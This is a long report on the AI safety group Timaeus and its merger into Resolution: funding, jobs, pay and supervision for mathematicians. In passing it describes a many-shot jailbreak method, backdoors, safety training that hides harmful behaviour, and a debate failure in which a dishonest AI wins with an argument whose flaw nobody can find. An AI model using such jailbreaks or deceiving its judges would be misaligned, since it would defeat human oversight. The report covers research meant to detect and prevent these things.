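In April 2026 Timaeus moved the screening call to immediately after its review of applications. The remaining steps were an optional but encouraged coding assessment, a paid work test, an interview, references and an offer. Applicants submitted a CV, a short statement of motivation, links to publications or code, and a description of a project that showed why they would suit a particular role. Strong candidates from earlier rounds, including people who had applied through MATS, could skip some steps. The new process suited theorists better because they could talk to somebody first and the coding assessment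 was optional.

Timaeus reviewed applications as they arrived in every round from January 2025 onwards, and could make offers before the deadline, so waiting until the last day was risky.

### A new mathematics graduate in April 2026

How would someone with a new doctorate in algebraic geometry, one published paper, and no programming experience beyond a few short Python scripts have fared in the last round?

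A mathematician without substantial software experience did not qualify for the engineer's job at Timaeus, however much geometry they knew. A bachelor's degree in mathematics met the formal education requirement, so a doctorate was more than enough. But Timaeus also required a strong software background, experience with PyTorch, and a record of building research infrastructure or machine-learning systems that people use.

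Of the three kinds of scientist, the experimentalist needed strong PyTorch skills and experience of training models across many processors, and the sampling specialist needed years of computational statistics. The graduate was best suited to the theorist role, because they had the preferred degree, could prove theorems, and knew the field on which SLT rests. A lack of programming skills was a disadvantage but did not rule anyone out.

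Timaeus required all its scientists, including theorists, to have a deep understanding of the fundamentals of machine learning, which a doctorate in geometry normally doesn't cover. Graduates also had to show independent research judgement, which is hard to demonstrate with one paper that may have started as a supervisor's idea.

A well-chosen project could have helped with several of these gaps. Timaeus had published a free Python package, devinterp, with introductory notebooks for estimating LLCs. The graduate could have taken a small network, calculated its learning coefficient by hand using one or two blow-ups, estimated the same number with the package, and explained any disagreement. This would take a geometer a few weeks with some help from an AI assistant. It would have shown a formal result leading to a testable prediction, and Timaeus could have judged it far more easily than a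 thesis on moduli spaces.

A mathematician who fit only one profile was not assured of a post. Timaeus had three scientist posts but did not promise to fill one from each profile, and it expected many of its best candidates to fit more than one. A geometer who could also run experiments would have been a safer choice. The preference for supervising experience also favoured older applicants, since few people have supervised graduate students by the time they finish graduate school.

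A graduate who was hired would probably have started near the bottom of the pay range, at about $80,000 for remote work or $100,000 at a hub. Even $80,000 was well above the starting salary of the Amsterdam postdoc in SLT advertised that winter. Timaeus aimed to make its first offers by late May for a June start, so new hires would have arrived just as it was merging into what became Resolution.

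## Where the money came from

Timaeus always depended on grants and donations. It began with about $142,000 for a six-month project and had about $2.5 million for 2025. The awards in between help explain why it offered six-month contracts one year and salaries the next.

### The first $142,000

In the summer of 2023, the four founders applied for money to run their six-month test of developmental interpretability through Manifund, a charity that gives individuals, known as regrantors, budgets to pass on to projects they like. They wrote in their application that they had no other funding yet, but had requests pending at Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). As evidence of interest, they could point to their summit in Berkeley, which had drawn about 40 participants in person and 140 online.

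By October, Timaeus had a $142,000 grant through Manifund, led mainly by Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. That August, the group had budgeted $70,000 for research assistants, about half the amount of the grant.

In its review of 2024, Timaeus gave its initial budget as $145,000, while Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) puts the grant at $143,000. Neither source explains the difference, but late donations and rounding probably account for it. Manifund says Timaeus raised $599,700 in total in 2023. Subtracting the $455,400 another donor gave that autumn leaves $144,300, which rounds to $145,000 to the nearest five thousand.

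Timaeus used Ashgro as its fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for projects that lack charitable status. Ashgro also sponsored several other small AI safety groups. Fiscal sponsorship lets a new group accept donations before it has set up a charity. In a $670,000 budget from mid-2024, Timaeus set aside $85,000, nearly 13%, for sponsorship costs and a financial buffer, but did not say how much was for Ashgro. By 2025, Timaeus could receive grants directly as Timaeus Research Inc.

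### What funders actually gave

In October 2023 Timaeus said it could use another $500,000. It also planned to raise $1 million to $5 million in the second quarter of 2024 if its research went as hoped. Most of the $500,000 arrived. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed $426,000 for Timaeus, plus $29,400 through Lightspeed Grants. Both sums came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn also funded related work outside Timaeus, giving $20,000 to the organisers of the SLT summit and $50,900 to a project listed as "Carroll Developmental Interpretability".

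SFF advises Tallinn through a procedure that suits unproven ideas. Each recommender estimates how much good every additional dollar would do at each applicant organisation. An algorithm then lets the recommenders take turns allocating money according to those estimates, and Tallinn decides how much to defer to each. SFF says the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them find acceptable.

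Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a further $343,000 from Tallinn, again through Ashgro. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $276,000, of which only $70,000 was unconditional. Tallinn pledged the other $206,000 as matching funds, at 75 cents for every dollar Timaeus raised elsewhere by 30 September 2026. Timaeus would have needed about $275,000 in outside donations to claim it all. The merger came three months before the deadline, and it is unclear how much of the pledge anyone claimed.

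The largest award that the funder itself documented came in January 2025. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) lists two grants, totalling $1,557,000, that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended. Manifund reports that Timaeus received $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. The $1.5 million is probably the total of the two January grants, which would make the $2 million a later award, but Manifund's post is the only source for the $2 million.

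Three other funders contributed amounts that are not public. In mid-2024 Timaeus reported $800,000 in funding since October 2023 from Manifund, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF). If that total includes the original Manifund grant, the Long-Term Future Fund and AISTOF together gave about $200,000. If it doesn't, they may have given nearer $345,000. The third funder, AISI, also made grants, and Hoogland says it funded the paper on compression by Urdshals and colleagues. AISI employed Lau, one of the paper's lead authors, so it was a collaborator as well as a funder.

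There is no sign of a separate grant of computing time. In early 2024, Timaeus named compute as one of its main needs, and later that year it budgeted cash for it.

The table lists awards only.

| Date | Funder | Award | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Manifund regrantors and other donors | $142,000 | Timaeus |
| Autumn 2023 | Jaan Tallinn | $455,400 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| By mid-2024 | Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF | Not public | Timaeus |
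| 2024 | Manifund donors | $80,680 | Timaeus |
| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | $343,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,557,000 | Good Ventures |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $2 million | Manifund |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $70,000, plus up to $206,000 in matching funds | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| By October 2025 | AISI | Not public | Timaeus |

The known amounts total about $4.6 million, excluding the matching pledge. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, under its old and new names, account for 95% of that, or 92% if we leave out the $2 million. Including the unpublished grants would lower the share somewhat.

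### The request that mostly failed

Timaeus asked for $670,000 on Manifund in mid-2024 and received only the $80,680 shown in the table. It wanted to fund eight months of work and have enough money to last about a year instead of six months. It divided the request into $100,000 to finish partly funded projects, $410,000 for new ones, and $160,000 for two more assistants and more compute to speed up the work.

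Three-quarters of the money was for people. Timaeus budgeted $355,000 for research staff equivalent to 3.4 full-time posts, or about $157,000 per post per year. The assistants it advertised for that July would have earned less than half that. Taxes and some better-paid senior researchers could explain part of the gap, but Timaeus did not break the figure down.

It proposed four new projects:

- A study of whether training's preference for simple solutions explains why safety training can hide a harmful behaviour instead of removing it.
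- A way to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off.
- A study of many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user overcomes a model's safeguards by filling a long prompt with examples of the forbidden behaviour.
- An evaluation that would look at how a model achieves its results as well as how good they are.

Timaeus dropped the jailbreaking project and never built the backdoor detector, though other researchers later used its Bayesian influence function to detect backdoors. It went straight to the evaluation, which it called "singular psychometrics", and worked with AISI to distinguish models that had memorised a benchmark from models that could generalise. Timaeus never published that project because other researchers had independently arrived at some of the main ideas, but it used some of the remaining material in the compression paper. The work on simple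 solutions was the most successful, leading to the position paper by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues and to patterning.

Hoogland closed the jailbreaking project in August 2026, citing both the missing funding and changes in research priorities. The changes in priorities probably mattered at least as much, because Timaeus had about $2.5 million within months and still did not return to the project.

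### How grants shaped the jobs

When Timaeus admitted in February 2024 that its pay was well below standard, it had enough money to last until October and was still raising funds for the year. It said its team accepted the low pay because they believed in the mission. By mid-2024 it had enough money to last until 1 January 2025. That July it sought two assistants on six-month contracts, which would have ended at about the time the money ran out.

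The Open Philanthropy grants are dated January 2025, the same month Timaeus first advertised full-time salaried posts, which it planned to fill from April. This is the clearest case of a change in funding coinciding with a change in the jobs. A year later, Timaeus went back to hourly contracts tied to particular grants, presumably because the general grants already covered the existing staff and it needed more money to hire anyone else.

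Short-term funding is riskier for mathematicians than for engineers. A theorist whose grant runs out after six months may have only an unfinished proof, while an engineer would have six months of useful experience and a large job market.

### Money per head in 2025

Timaeus had eight people in February 2025 and expected to have twelve soon. Dividing $2.5 million equally gives $312,500 each for eight people, or about $208,000 each for twelve. If four people had joined at the start of April, the average headcount for the year would have been eleven, or about $227,000 each. At the start, $145,000 among four founders came to $36,250 each for six months, and the same budget had to pay for assistants.

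These figures had to cover compute, travel, benefits, employment taxes and administration as well as salaries. If staff costs made up three-quarters of spending, as in the 2024 request, a team of twelve would have had about $155,000 per person for pay, benefits and taxes. That is compatible with the advertised salaries of up to $140,000. But compute may well have taken a larger share in 2025, when Timaeus was moving to much bigger models.

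The headcount is uncertain too. Timaeus counted 6.5 full-time equivalents in mid-2024, so at least one person was part-time, and a team of eight may have filled fewer than eight full-time posts. Some of the $2.5 million may have been a reserve for 2026. The calculation shows that Timaeus could afford ordinary professional salaries by 2025, but it doesn't show what Timaeus paid anyone.

### Donors who were also advisers

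Several early donors had close ties to the people they funded. Hubinger had supervised Hoogland at MATS and was one of the two advisers Timaeus named at its launch. Kidd co-directs MATS and, according to Kidd's comment on Manifund, often works from FAR.Labs, a shared office where Hoogland also worked. Adam Gleave, who supported the 2024 request, leads FAR.AI, which runs the office.

Gleave disclosed that he was an informal adviser who met team members about once a month, and that FAR.AI might earn a little rent if Timaeus grew. He had no formal power over Timaeus. He also said that he had not evaluated the research in depth and did not understand SLT well enough to say whether the approach would work. He was somewhat sceptical because he had seen other elegant approximations explain little about real networks. But the team impressed him, and he expected it to recognise a dead end and change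 direction. Austin Chen of Manifund approved the grant and said that donors may have such conflicts of interest as long as they disclose them.

Support of this kind is not independent evidence that the mathematics is sound, because Gleave acknowledged that he was betting on people he knew.

The funders were also linked to each other. In 2023 Tallinn gave the Long-Term Future Fund more than $760,000 through SFF and Lightspeed Grants, and in 2024 SFF recommended $90,000 from Tallinn for Manifund and $639,000 for MATS. AISTOF later joined AISI as a partner in the Alignment Project. The funding was therefore less diverse than a list of seven or eight funders suggests. If Tallinn or Open Philanthropy had lost interest in SLT, some of the others might have had less to give or have heard the same doubts from the same people. SFF recognises the problem, and its matching pledges are partly meant to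 make organisations less dependent on SFF.

There is still a good case for such donors when an idea is untested. In August 2023 a professional grantmaker would have found few results to assess, while Hubinger had seen Hoogland work. Knowing him was some of the best evidence available, and being wrong would have cost $142,000. Friends can also decide quickly, which matters if AI will soon be dangerous. Manifund complains of "funder chicken", in which each funder holds back in the hope that another will pay. Hoogland told Manifund that its grant let the team start months earlier.

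Manifund goes too far in treating the grant as a venture investment. It credits Timaeus with a fifth of Resolution's $160 million grant, divides that $32 million by the $599,700 raised in 2023, and gets a 53-fold return. The one-fifth share is a guess, and the calculation counts money raised as progress on alignment. Manifund also chose this example after it had succeeded. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) repeats the figure in an appeal for donations.

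Relying on acquaintance is also harder to justify for larger grants. By 2025 outsiders could examine Timaeus's papers, so a funder considering $1.5 million had less excuse for relying on friends. The known record is fairly reassuring, since the donors who were also advisers gave mainly small, early sums, and most of the money came later from a large professional grantmaker. AISI is the exception, because it funded Timaeus, did research with it, and then supplied people for the merger.

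Early money for work like this may now be harder to get from the sources that funded the first SLT researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for Carroll's posts on SLT, is closing. EA Funds is launching a Transformative AI Fund with an initial $1 million or so. It accepts applications from individuals, so a mathematician without an employer could apply.

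## The move into Resolution and the jobs it offers

Seven people founded Resolution in June 2026, originally under the name Sequent. Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus, and Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Irving was chief scientist. More researchers from Timaeus and from AISI's alignment team joined them.

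Irving, now Resolution's chief scientist, told 80,000 Hours that he left AISI for family reasons. Before joining AISI, he worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, where he helped establish the standard alignment technique of rewarding a model for answers that people prefer.

### What became of Timaeus

Timaeus stopped hiring, but it is unclear whether Timaeus Research Inc., which could receive its later grants, still legally exists. The founders had a reason to keep it for a while, since Tallinn's matching pledge to Timaeus ran until 30 September 2026. It is also unclear how many of the roughly twenty staff moved to Resolution. The launch post names the four founders but not the other Timaeus researchers it mentions.

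The SLT programme did move to Resolution. Wang, Donoway and Murfet were there when they published their test of patterning on a reward model, and in October Resolution announced a computer-checked proof of Hironaka's theorem, on which Watanabe's theory depends. However, SLT was the basis of nearly everything Timaeus did, whereas at Resolution it is only one part of learning theory, which is one of six research areas. A geometer who turns out not to like SLT can therefore look for other theoretical work in the same organisation, but SLT has to share the budget with the five other areas.

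### Why the founders wanted a large organisation

Resolution argued in its launch post that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how developers train the largest models, and that small nonprofits would find it immensely hard to do so within two or three years. Timaeus is a fair example, since it had too few people and too little money for the engineering required to do spectroscopy on a frontier model.

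Size also affects access to the strongest AI models. Companies now sometimes hold these back for a long time after building them, and may refuse to share them with an outside group that cannot keep them secure. A large organisation can spread the cost of good security over several research programmes. The founders expect most of their impact to come from running AI agents in bulk, and a large organisation can also raise enough money to do this.

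Their other reason concerns the research. They think SLT may show when to intervene in training, but cannot show what behaviour to aim for. Scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people can no longer check unaided, might supply that aim, but it is difficult unless researchers understand which habits a model is likely to learn. If superintelligence is only a few years away, and the two groups work in separate organisations and compare notes every six months, they will have few chances to learn from each other before it arrives.

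I find the case for more money stronger than the case for a single organisation. Two smaller theory groups, ARC and Simplex, were expanding at the same time, and separate groups could in principle share an office or a security team. The founders concede that experienced researchers are scarce and that Resolution may make the shortage worse by recruiting people who would otherwise have started something of their own.

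Joining an AI company would have solved the problem of access to models. The founders stayed out partly so they could speak out if they found only obstacles, and partly because they believed that safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental.

### The grant and the pace of hiring

The founders initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. Resolution got a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, about 35 times the total of all known awards to Timaeus. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on both how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the initial conversation.

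Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Timaeus drew most of its money from two sources, so Resolution is even more exposed to one funder's change of mind, although its staff need not worry about grants that run out after six months. Resolution plans to seek larger sums from a mix of funders once it can show that partly automated research works.

At launch, the founders aimed for 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years. They evidently sped up, because a later advertisement, *Operations Staff* on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, describes an organisation growing to more than 60 people in six months. The conditional part of the grant gives Resolution a financial reason to hurry.

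Resolution's current headcount is uncertain. Its announcements and the patterning paper name fourteen people: the seven founders, five researchers in agent foundations, and Wang and Donoway. The total is probably much higher, since this list leaves out most of the people who came over from Timaeus and AISI.

### Research directors

Resolution calls its structure federated. A handful of research directors report to Irving, and each runs an area with wide freedom over its direction, culture and hiring. The founders hoped this would keep what makes small teams work, such as opinionated leadership and little time spent on coordination.

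An applicant's choice of area therefore matters nearly as much as the choice of employer. Two directors could reasonably disagree about whether to hire a number theorist with no programming experience, and each could act on their own view.

The launch post did not assign areas to directors, though Murfet would be the obvious person to run learning theory. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the initial areas were learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas (the characters a language model can take on), agent foundations and philosophy, and he invited people to propose others.

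### The work open to mathematicians

Learning theory at Resolution includes SLT, other theories of deep learning, and computational mechanics, which studies what a system must remember about the past to predict the future. Among other results, the founders want asymptotic guarantees, which are theorems showing that a given training method, with enough training time and data, reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level. Such theorems exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to make assumptions about the training process, prove what follows, and then try to bring real training closer to those assumptions, instead of proving the theorems for neural networks. Much of the mathematician's skill would lie in finding assumptions that are strong enough to give a theorem but weak enough to approximate in practice.

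Scalable oversight draws on complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. In one proposed method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge, and the hope is that honesty is the winning strategy. Irving described to 80,000 Hours how this can fail. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran debates between people about physics problems, with a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes found and fixed flaws in the rules over several rounds, but one persisted. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could locate the mistake in it. The honest debater could only insist that there was a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one would reply that a real mistake could be pointed out.

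Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments, and nobody has a good solution. It is easy to state mathematically because it depends on the limits of the debaters' computing power, since an opponent with unlimited computing power would always find the flaw. A theorist could look for different rules under which the honest side still wins when both debaters are strong but limited. Experiments with today's models don't help much, because according to Irving their accuracy drops sharply after a few turns of argument.

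Some of the work also borders on learning theory. Even if honesty is the best strategy in some version of debate, training might never lead to it. Game theory can identify the stable outcomes, and learning theory might show which of them training can reach.

The agent foundations team, which had joined by September 2026, does the most abstract work. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists its members as Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They work in the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older nonprofit, and are looking for a theory of minds that could support precise reasoning about an AI system after it has learned a great deal, altered itself and dealt with other agents. Their current projects concern how minds form concepts, what makes trust and authority legitimate, and better foundations for game theory. The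 team is likely to suit people who enjoy problems that still lack definitions, and to suit logicians and probabilists better than geometers.

### Formal proof

Resolution also wants people who can work with Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs. It has advertised for a Lean Engineer in Berkeley on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, and its Research Engineer listing there includes building tools for autoformalization, the use of AI to turn ordinary mathematics into Lean.

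The proof of Hironaka's theorem is an example of this work. As Clark recounts in *Import AI 478* (2026), one researcher used AI agents to help write a short plan that a person could follow and a 112-page plan that broke the published mathematics into small steps. The researcher then gave the long plan to an orchestrating agent, which assigned other agents to do the mathematics, write the Lean code and check progress. They produced about 600,000 lines in about a week. The computing cost an estimated $135,000, slightly less than a year's pay for Resolution's most junior remote engineer.

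Resolution has already used the resulting library to extend parts of SLT and expects it to help with the theory of sampling. Progress there would be valuable because Ji and colleagues found that sampling was the weakest part of the measurements in large models.

Others report similar speed. Armstrong (2026), a mathematician at the Sorbonne, writes in *Autoformalization is now very easy* that formalizing research mathematics went from possible to easy in six months. Armstrong and several collaborators took about 36 hours to formalize a 145-page paper that Armstrong had co-written.

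So fluency in Lean may not be a rare skill for long. Knowing how to read what the agents have written could stay valuable for longer. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody has to check that the statement means what the mathematician intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, warns that AI-generated Lean code is informative only once certain tests have been run, and that in many cases nobody has run them systematically. One example is OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Formalization still offers protection. The three papers since withdrawn from that release over a sign error had not been formalized.

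### What the jobs pay

Resolution's September 2026 advertisement, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, gives the fullest published terms. It lists mathematics as a relevant doctoral field, so a mathematician with philosophical interests could have applied. The table compares its salaries with those for research engineers.

| Level | Philosophy research scientist, Berkeley | Research engineer, in person | Research engineer, remote |
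|---|---|---|---|
| L3 | $236,000 | $236,000 | $141,000 |
| L4 | $346,000 | $346,000 | $208,000 |
| L5 | $451,000 | $451,000 | $270,000 |
| L6 | $670,000 | $670,000 | $402,000 |
| L7 | $930,000 | $930,000 | $738,000 |

Resolution pays philosophers and engineers the same at every level, so it probably has one pay scale for all its technical staff. That scale would include theorists, though the job board's general *Research Scientist* listing, which covers learning theory, complexity theory and scalable oversight, gives no salary.

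In philosophy, Resolution expected strong scientists who could see a well-defined project through to join at L3 or L4. It expected someone able to lead a larger, vaguer area to join at L5, and kept higher levels for exceptional people. The realistic range for a mathematician a few years past the doctorate is therefore $236,000 to $346,000, and the $930,000 figure has little relevance. Even $236,000 is more than the most Timaeus offered in its last round.

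Salaries for sixty people at L4 in Berkeley would total about $21 million a year. The base grant alone could cover this for five years if spent on nothing else, so Resolution can afford these rates and still spend heavily on computing.

Location now makes a large difference to pay and hiring. Resolution pays remote engineers about 60% of the in-person rate up to L6. The rate is 79% at L7, which may be a mistake, since an AI system wrote the listing's text. Resolution considers remote engineers only in exceptional cases, and the philosophy job was in Berkeley. Timaeus was remote-first and paid a bonus for working in Melbourne. Resolution still has researchers in Melbourne, but a mathematician who wants to stay in Australia is probably worse off than before, at least compared with colleagues willing to move. Resolution does sponsor visas for Berkeley.

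The selection process for the philosophy post suited theorists better than most selection processes at Timaeus. Candidates sent a CV and a cover letter of up to 500 words, had a short interview with the head of the research area, and then took a paid, timed work test. Senior staff might also speak to them before Resolution contacted referees. The advertisement mentions no coding test and lists the ability to run experiments as an advantage. Resolution is hiring mainly people who can already work without close mentoring.

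### What automation leaves for mathematicians

Resolution is betting that AI will take over theoretical research before experimental work. Irving argues that theory may be easier to automate because AI models do best at tasks where a computer can check the answer. A computer can check a proof, whereas the results of an experiment usually need interpreting. The founders thought the time was right because coding agents had improved enough since late 2025 to run experiments, and because AI had recently disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture about points in the plane.

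Judgement about what to prove is much harder to grade. The founders believe that current AI models have less of this judgement than the best researchers, who acquired it through long experience and close mentoring. So they want each expert to direct a large amount of automated work, as a successful professor runs a big laboratory. Theory and experiment would then filter ideas separately. The founders expect to need both because their proofs will be about simplified models, so an idea that survives an attempted proof can still fail an experiment.

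The agents' proof of Hironaka's theorem supports the part of this argument about execution. It isn't evidence about judgement either way, because Hironaka proved the theorem in 1964 and the agents followed a route already in the literature.

If the argument is right, Resolution can increasingly buy technical skill as computing time, but not yet the ability to tell that a definition is wrong or that a theorem's assumptions rule out every network anyone would train. Anthropic holds much the same view. It recently invited professors in quantitative subjects, among others, to apply for residencies of six weeks to six months, because it thinks framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing increasingly matter most. It did not ask for a background in machine learning, and the pay was equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, roughly L4 to L5 at Resolution.

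At first the founders expected much of the daily work to be writing instructions for coding agents, having one company's model check another's output, and ordinary software testing. A theorist who dislikes these tasks would probably be happier in a university.

Human judgement may not stay scarce for long. Irving thinks that AI's fuzzier abilities lag behind the easily marked ones, but not by years, and that superintelligence will most likely arrive in two or three years. Resolution also plans to collect data from its experts' work to give models better taste, so mathematicians who join will be helping to automate the skill that got them hired. That makes sense if the aim is to solve alignment quickly, but it's a strange basis for a long career, which matters to anyone thinking of giving up tenure.

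### Doubts about the plan

The founders are not confident that automation will work in time. Even an AI model that is trying to help makes mistakes, and some are very hard to catch when researchers have only their taste to guide them. The founders cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, which discusses these worries in detail. The difficulty is greatest in the work that Resolution says matters most. Lean rejects invalid proofs but will accept a consistent, elegant definition even if it is irrelevant to alignment. Resolution's philosophers will study whether people should delegate conceptual reasoning to models at all. This research is worth funding, but the rest of the organisation will be delegating such reasoning in the meantime.

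Gillen joined with different reservations. Gillen was unsure how much AI would speed up agent foundations, and thought research on automation might also make AI systems more capable in general, which would leave less time for alignment. Gillen's best guess is that Resolution will stick to using existing capabilities well, but the team does not want its arrival to count as a moral or technical endorsement of everything else Resolution does. The directors' considerable independence helps because it lets people who disagree about priorities work in the same building, though it would help less if one area's methods sped up the AI companies.

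Gillen also thinks that most technical safety research, including agent foundations, is unlikely to help much if superintelligence arrives soon, and that efforts to delay it should generally take priority. Irving's position is close to this, and he told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down was now, or some time ago.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligent AI for decades, is more pessimistic about the whole enterprise. He debated Irving for ninety minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said near the start that he expected aligning superintelligence to be more or less beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. The two had agreed to use the height of a hand to show how much they disagreed with each claim, and Irving indicated strong disagreement.

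This objection concerns what institutions like Resolution can achieve at all, so a bigger grant or a better theorem about neural networks would not answer it. If Yudkowsky is right, the most useful thing Resolution's mathematicians could produce is a convincing demonstration that the existing methods fail. Irving counts that as a success. He thinks nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that any current method of scalable oversight would keep working for a superintelligent system, and he hopes to show AI companies and governments exactly where the methods fail.

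## Who could supervise new researchers

Resolution can afford many more mathematicians than Timaeus could, but mathematicians new to machine learning also need teachers, who have been scarce throughout. In its October 2023 announcement, Timaeus described AI safety as "bottlenecked on senior researchers and mentorship capacity". Four months later, it listed senior researchers who could set directions and lead projects as its first need, above compute and funding. Only one of its six team members was a research lead.

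By February 2025, Timaeus's annual rate of funding had grown to almost nine times its initial level, but its team had only doubled, from four people to eight. Better pay and larger experiments account for part of the difference, and some recruits had not yet joined. The team more than doubled again over the next fourteen months, so the funding did eventually create jobs.

Few of those jobs suited beginners. Timaeus last advertised for research assistants in July 2024, when it was still short of money, and even then it wanted people who could work independently and remotely. From January 2025, when it could pay proper salaries, it looked for scientists who had research experience or could show independent judgement. Employers that can pay more tend to choose more experienced people, but a shortage of supervisors may also explain this preference, and would fit what Timaeus had been saying since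 its launch.

### Who reported to whom

According to Timaeus's two hiring notices of 2026, research engineers reported to Stan van Wingerden, the director of engineering, and research scientists reported to Daniel Murfet, the director of research. The engineer Timaeus sought in August 2025 was also to report to van Wingerden. In January 2026 Timaeus added that scientists assigned to a project would report to that project's research lead, so Murfet did not have to oversee everyone's daily work.

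Jesse Hoogland does not appear in these reporting lines, but he led several research projects, and the scientists on them presumably reported to him. Timaeus did not name its other research leads. Garrett Baker, first author on the paper that introduced susceptibilities, is plausibly one of them.

Van Wingerden could show an engineer how to build software that others rely on, and Hoogland could teach someone to design an experiment with SLT's tools. Murfet was the obvious person for a theorist to ask about a difficult proof in algebraic geometry, because nobody else at Timaeus had a documented career in pure mathematics.

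Supervision was also meant to be light. Most staff had two or three hours of scheduled meetings a week, including a weekly session to plan tasks, and scientists kept detailed research logs. Logs let supervisors follow the work without another meeting, which is useful in a team spread across time zones, but they are less useful to a researcher who does not yet know which results are worth recording.

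### What a mathematician new to machine learning needs

A supervisor's first job is to find a problem that the newcomer can finish. One example MATS gives of a theoretical project from the fellowship stream that Murfet and Hoogland led is proving convergence properties of the sampling methods behind the LLC and susceptibilities. For a real network, this is far too hard for a first project. Even the formulas from Rohan Hitchcock's doctoral research on samplers cover only two special classes of loss. Someone who knows the field could narrow the problem to losses with two or three parameters, in the product form that blow-ups produce, where the correct answer is known from theory. In the MATS stream, the mentors discussed ideas with each fellow and suggested several projects to choose from.

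The supervisor also has to check the mathematics, especially the assumptions. A trained geometer rarely needs help with the algebra, but a newcomer could spend months on a correct proof whose assumptions exclude every neural network. For example, many standard proofs that a sampler converges assume that the loss curves upwards at some minimum rate in every direction. Even the one-parameter loss w⁴ breaks this assumption, because its curvature at zero is zero. Only someone who knows both the proof technique and the networks is likely to notice early that a proof doesn't apply to singular models.

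Experimental practice takes longer to teach, because much of it is recognising when a number is wrong. Suppose a newcomer tests the sampler on the loss w⁴ with a million examples. About 93% of the settings it draws should lie within 0.06 of zero, and a step size of 0.0001 gives roughly that result. With a step size of 0.01, the random jolts are typically about 0.1. Once a value is more than about 0.04 from zero, the downhill correction overshoots and lands farther out on the other side. The overshoots keep growing, and the values become enormous within a few steps.

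That failure is obvious. A step size that is only slightly too large is more dangerous, because the run finishes and returns a believable but wrong LLC. An experienced colleague would change the step size and check whether the LLC changed. That check is easy to teach while looking at someone's screen, and the MATS fellows were expected to arrange pair-programming and debugging calls with teammates as needed.

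AI assistants can now explain an error message or write a test, which saves supervisors some time. But supervisors also have to direct them and check their work, and by April 2026 this had become the main bottleneck at Timaeus. When Murfet checked an AI's calculation, he had less time for newcomers. In 2023, human assistants ran the group's experiments for low pay, partly in exchange for mentoring. By 2026, AI assistants could run many such experiments, so newcomers had less to offer in return for supervision.

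### An illustration of supervisory capacity

Timaeus never published figures on supervision, so the numbers here are assumptions chosen to show how the arithmetic works. Suppose three people can supervise, each has eight hours a week for it, and each newcomer needs two hours a week. Then

places = supervisors × hours per supervisor ÷ hours per newcomer = 3 × 8 ÷ 2 = 12

The table shows what happens if one supervisor leaves, or if newcomers need twice as much help. Each supervisor still has eight hours a week.

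| Supervisors | Hours needed per newcomer | Total hours available | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 24 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 24 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

The formula does not include salaries, so doubling the budget would still leave twelve places unless the money paid for another supervisor or freed some of the existing supervisors' time.

Two hours a week per newcomer is a reasonable assumption. In its 2024 *Program Overview*, MATS told scholars to expect one to two hours a week with a mentor, and its *Autumn 2026* page promises at least one. The same page describes a stream at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that wants fellows with a strong mathematical background. Mentors there meet each fellow for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not uncommon. Eight hours a week per supervisor is probably generous, since that is a full working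 day for people who were also running an organisation.

The formula also treats supervisors as interchangeable, which they were not. If each theorist needs one of the two weekly hours from a mathematician, and only one of the three supervisors is a mathematician, his eight hours limit the group to eight theorists. If theorists need both hours from him, the limit is four. If he leaves, the group can take no theorists, although the table still shows eight places for other newcomers. Timaeus was closer to this situation than to one in which any supervisor could take any newcomer.

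Supervising researchers as a group takes less mentor time per person. Fellows in the MATS stream had a weekly team meeting with both mentors and an individual meeting with at least one of them every other week. If each meeting lasted an hour and the team had four fellows, the team meeting took two mentor-hours a week and the individual meetings another two. Each fellow then got an hour and a half of contact a week for one mentor-hour, whereas a lone fellow on the same terms would have taken two and a half mentor-hours. The time saved depends on projects being similar enough for everyone to benefit from the shared meeting, which is more likely for four people studying samplers than for a geometer, a statistician and two engineers.

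### Mentoring through MATS

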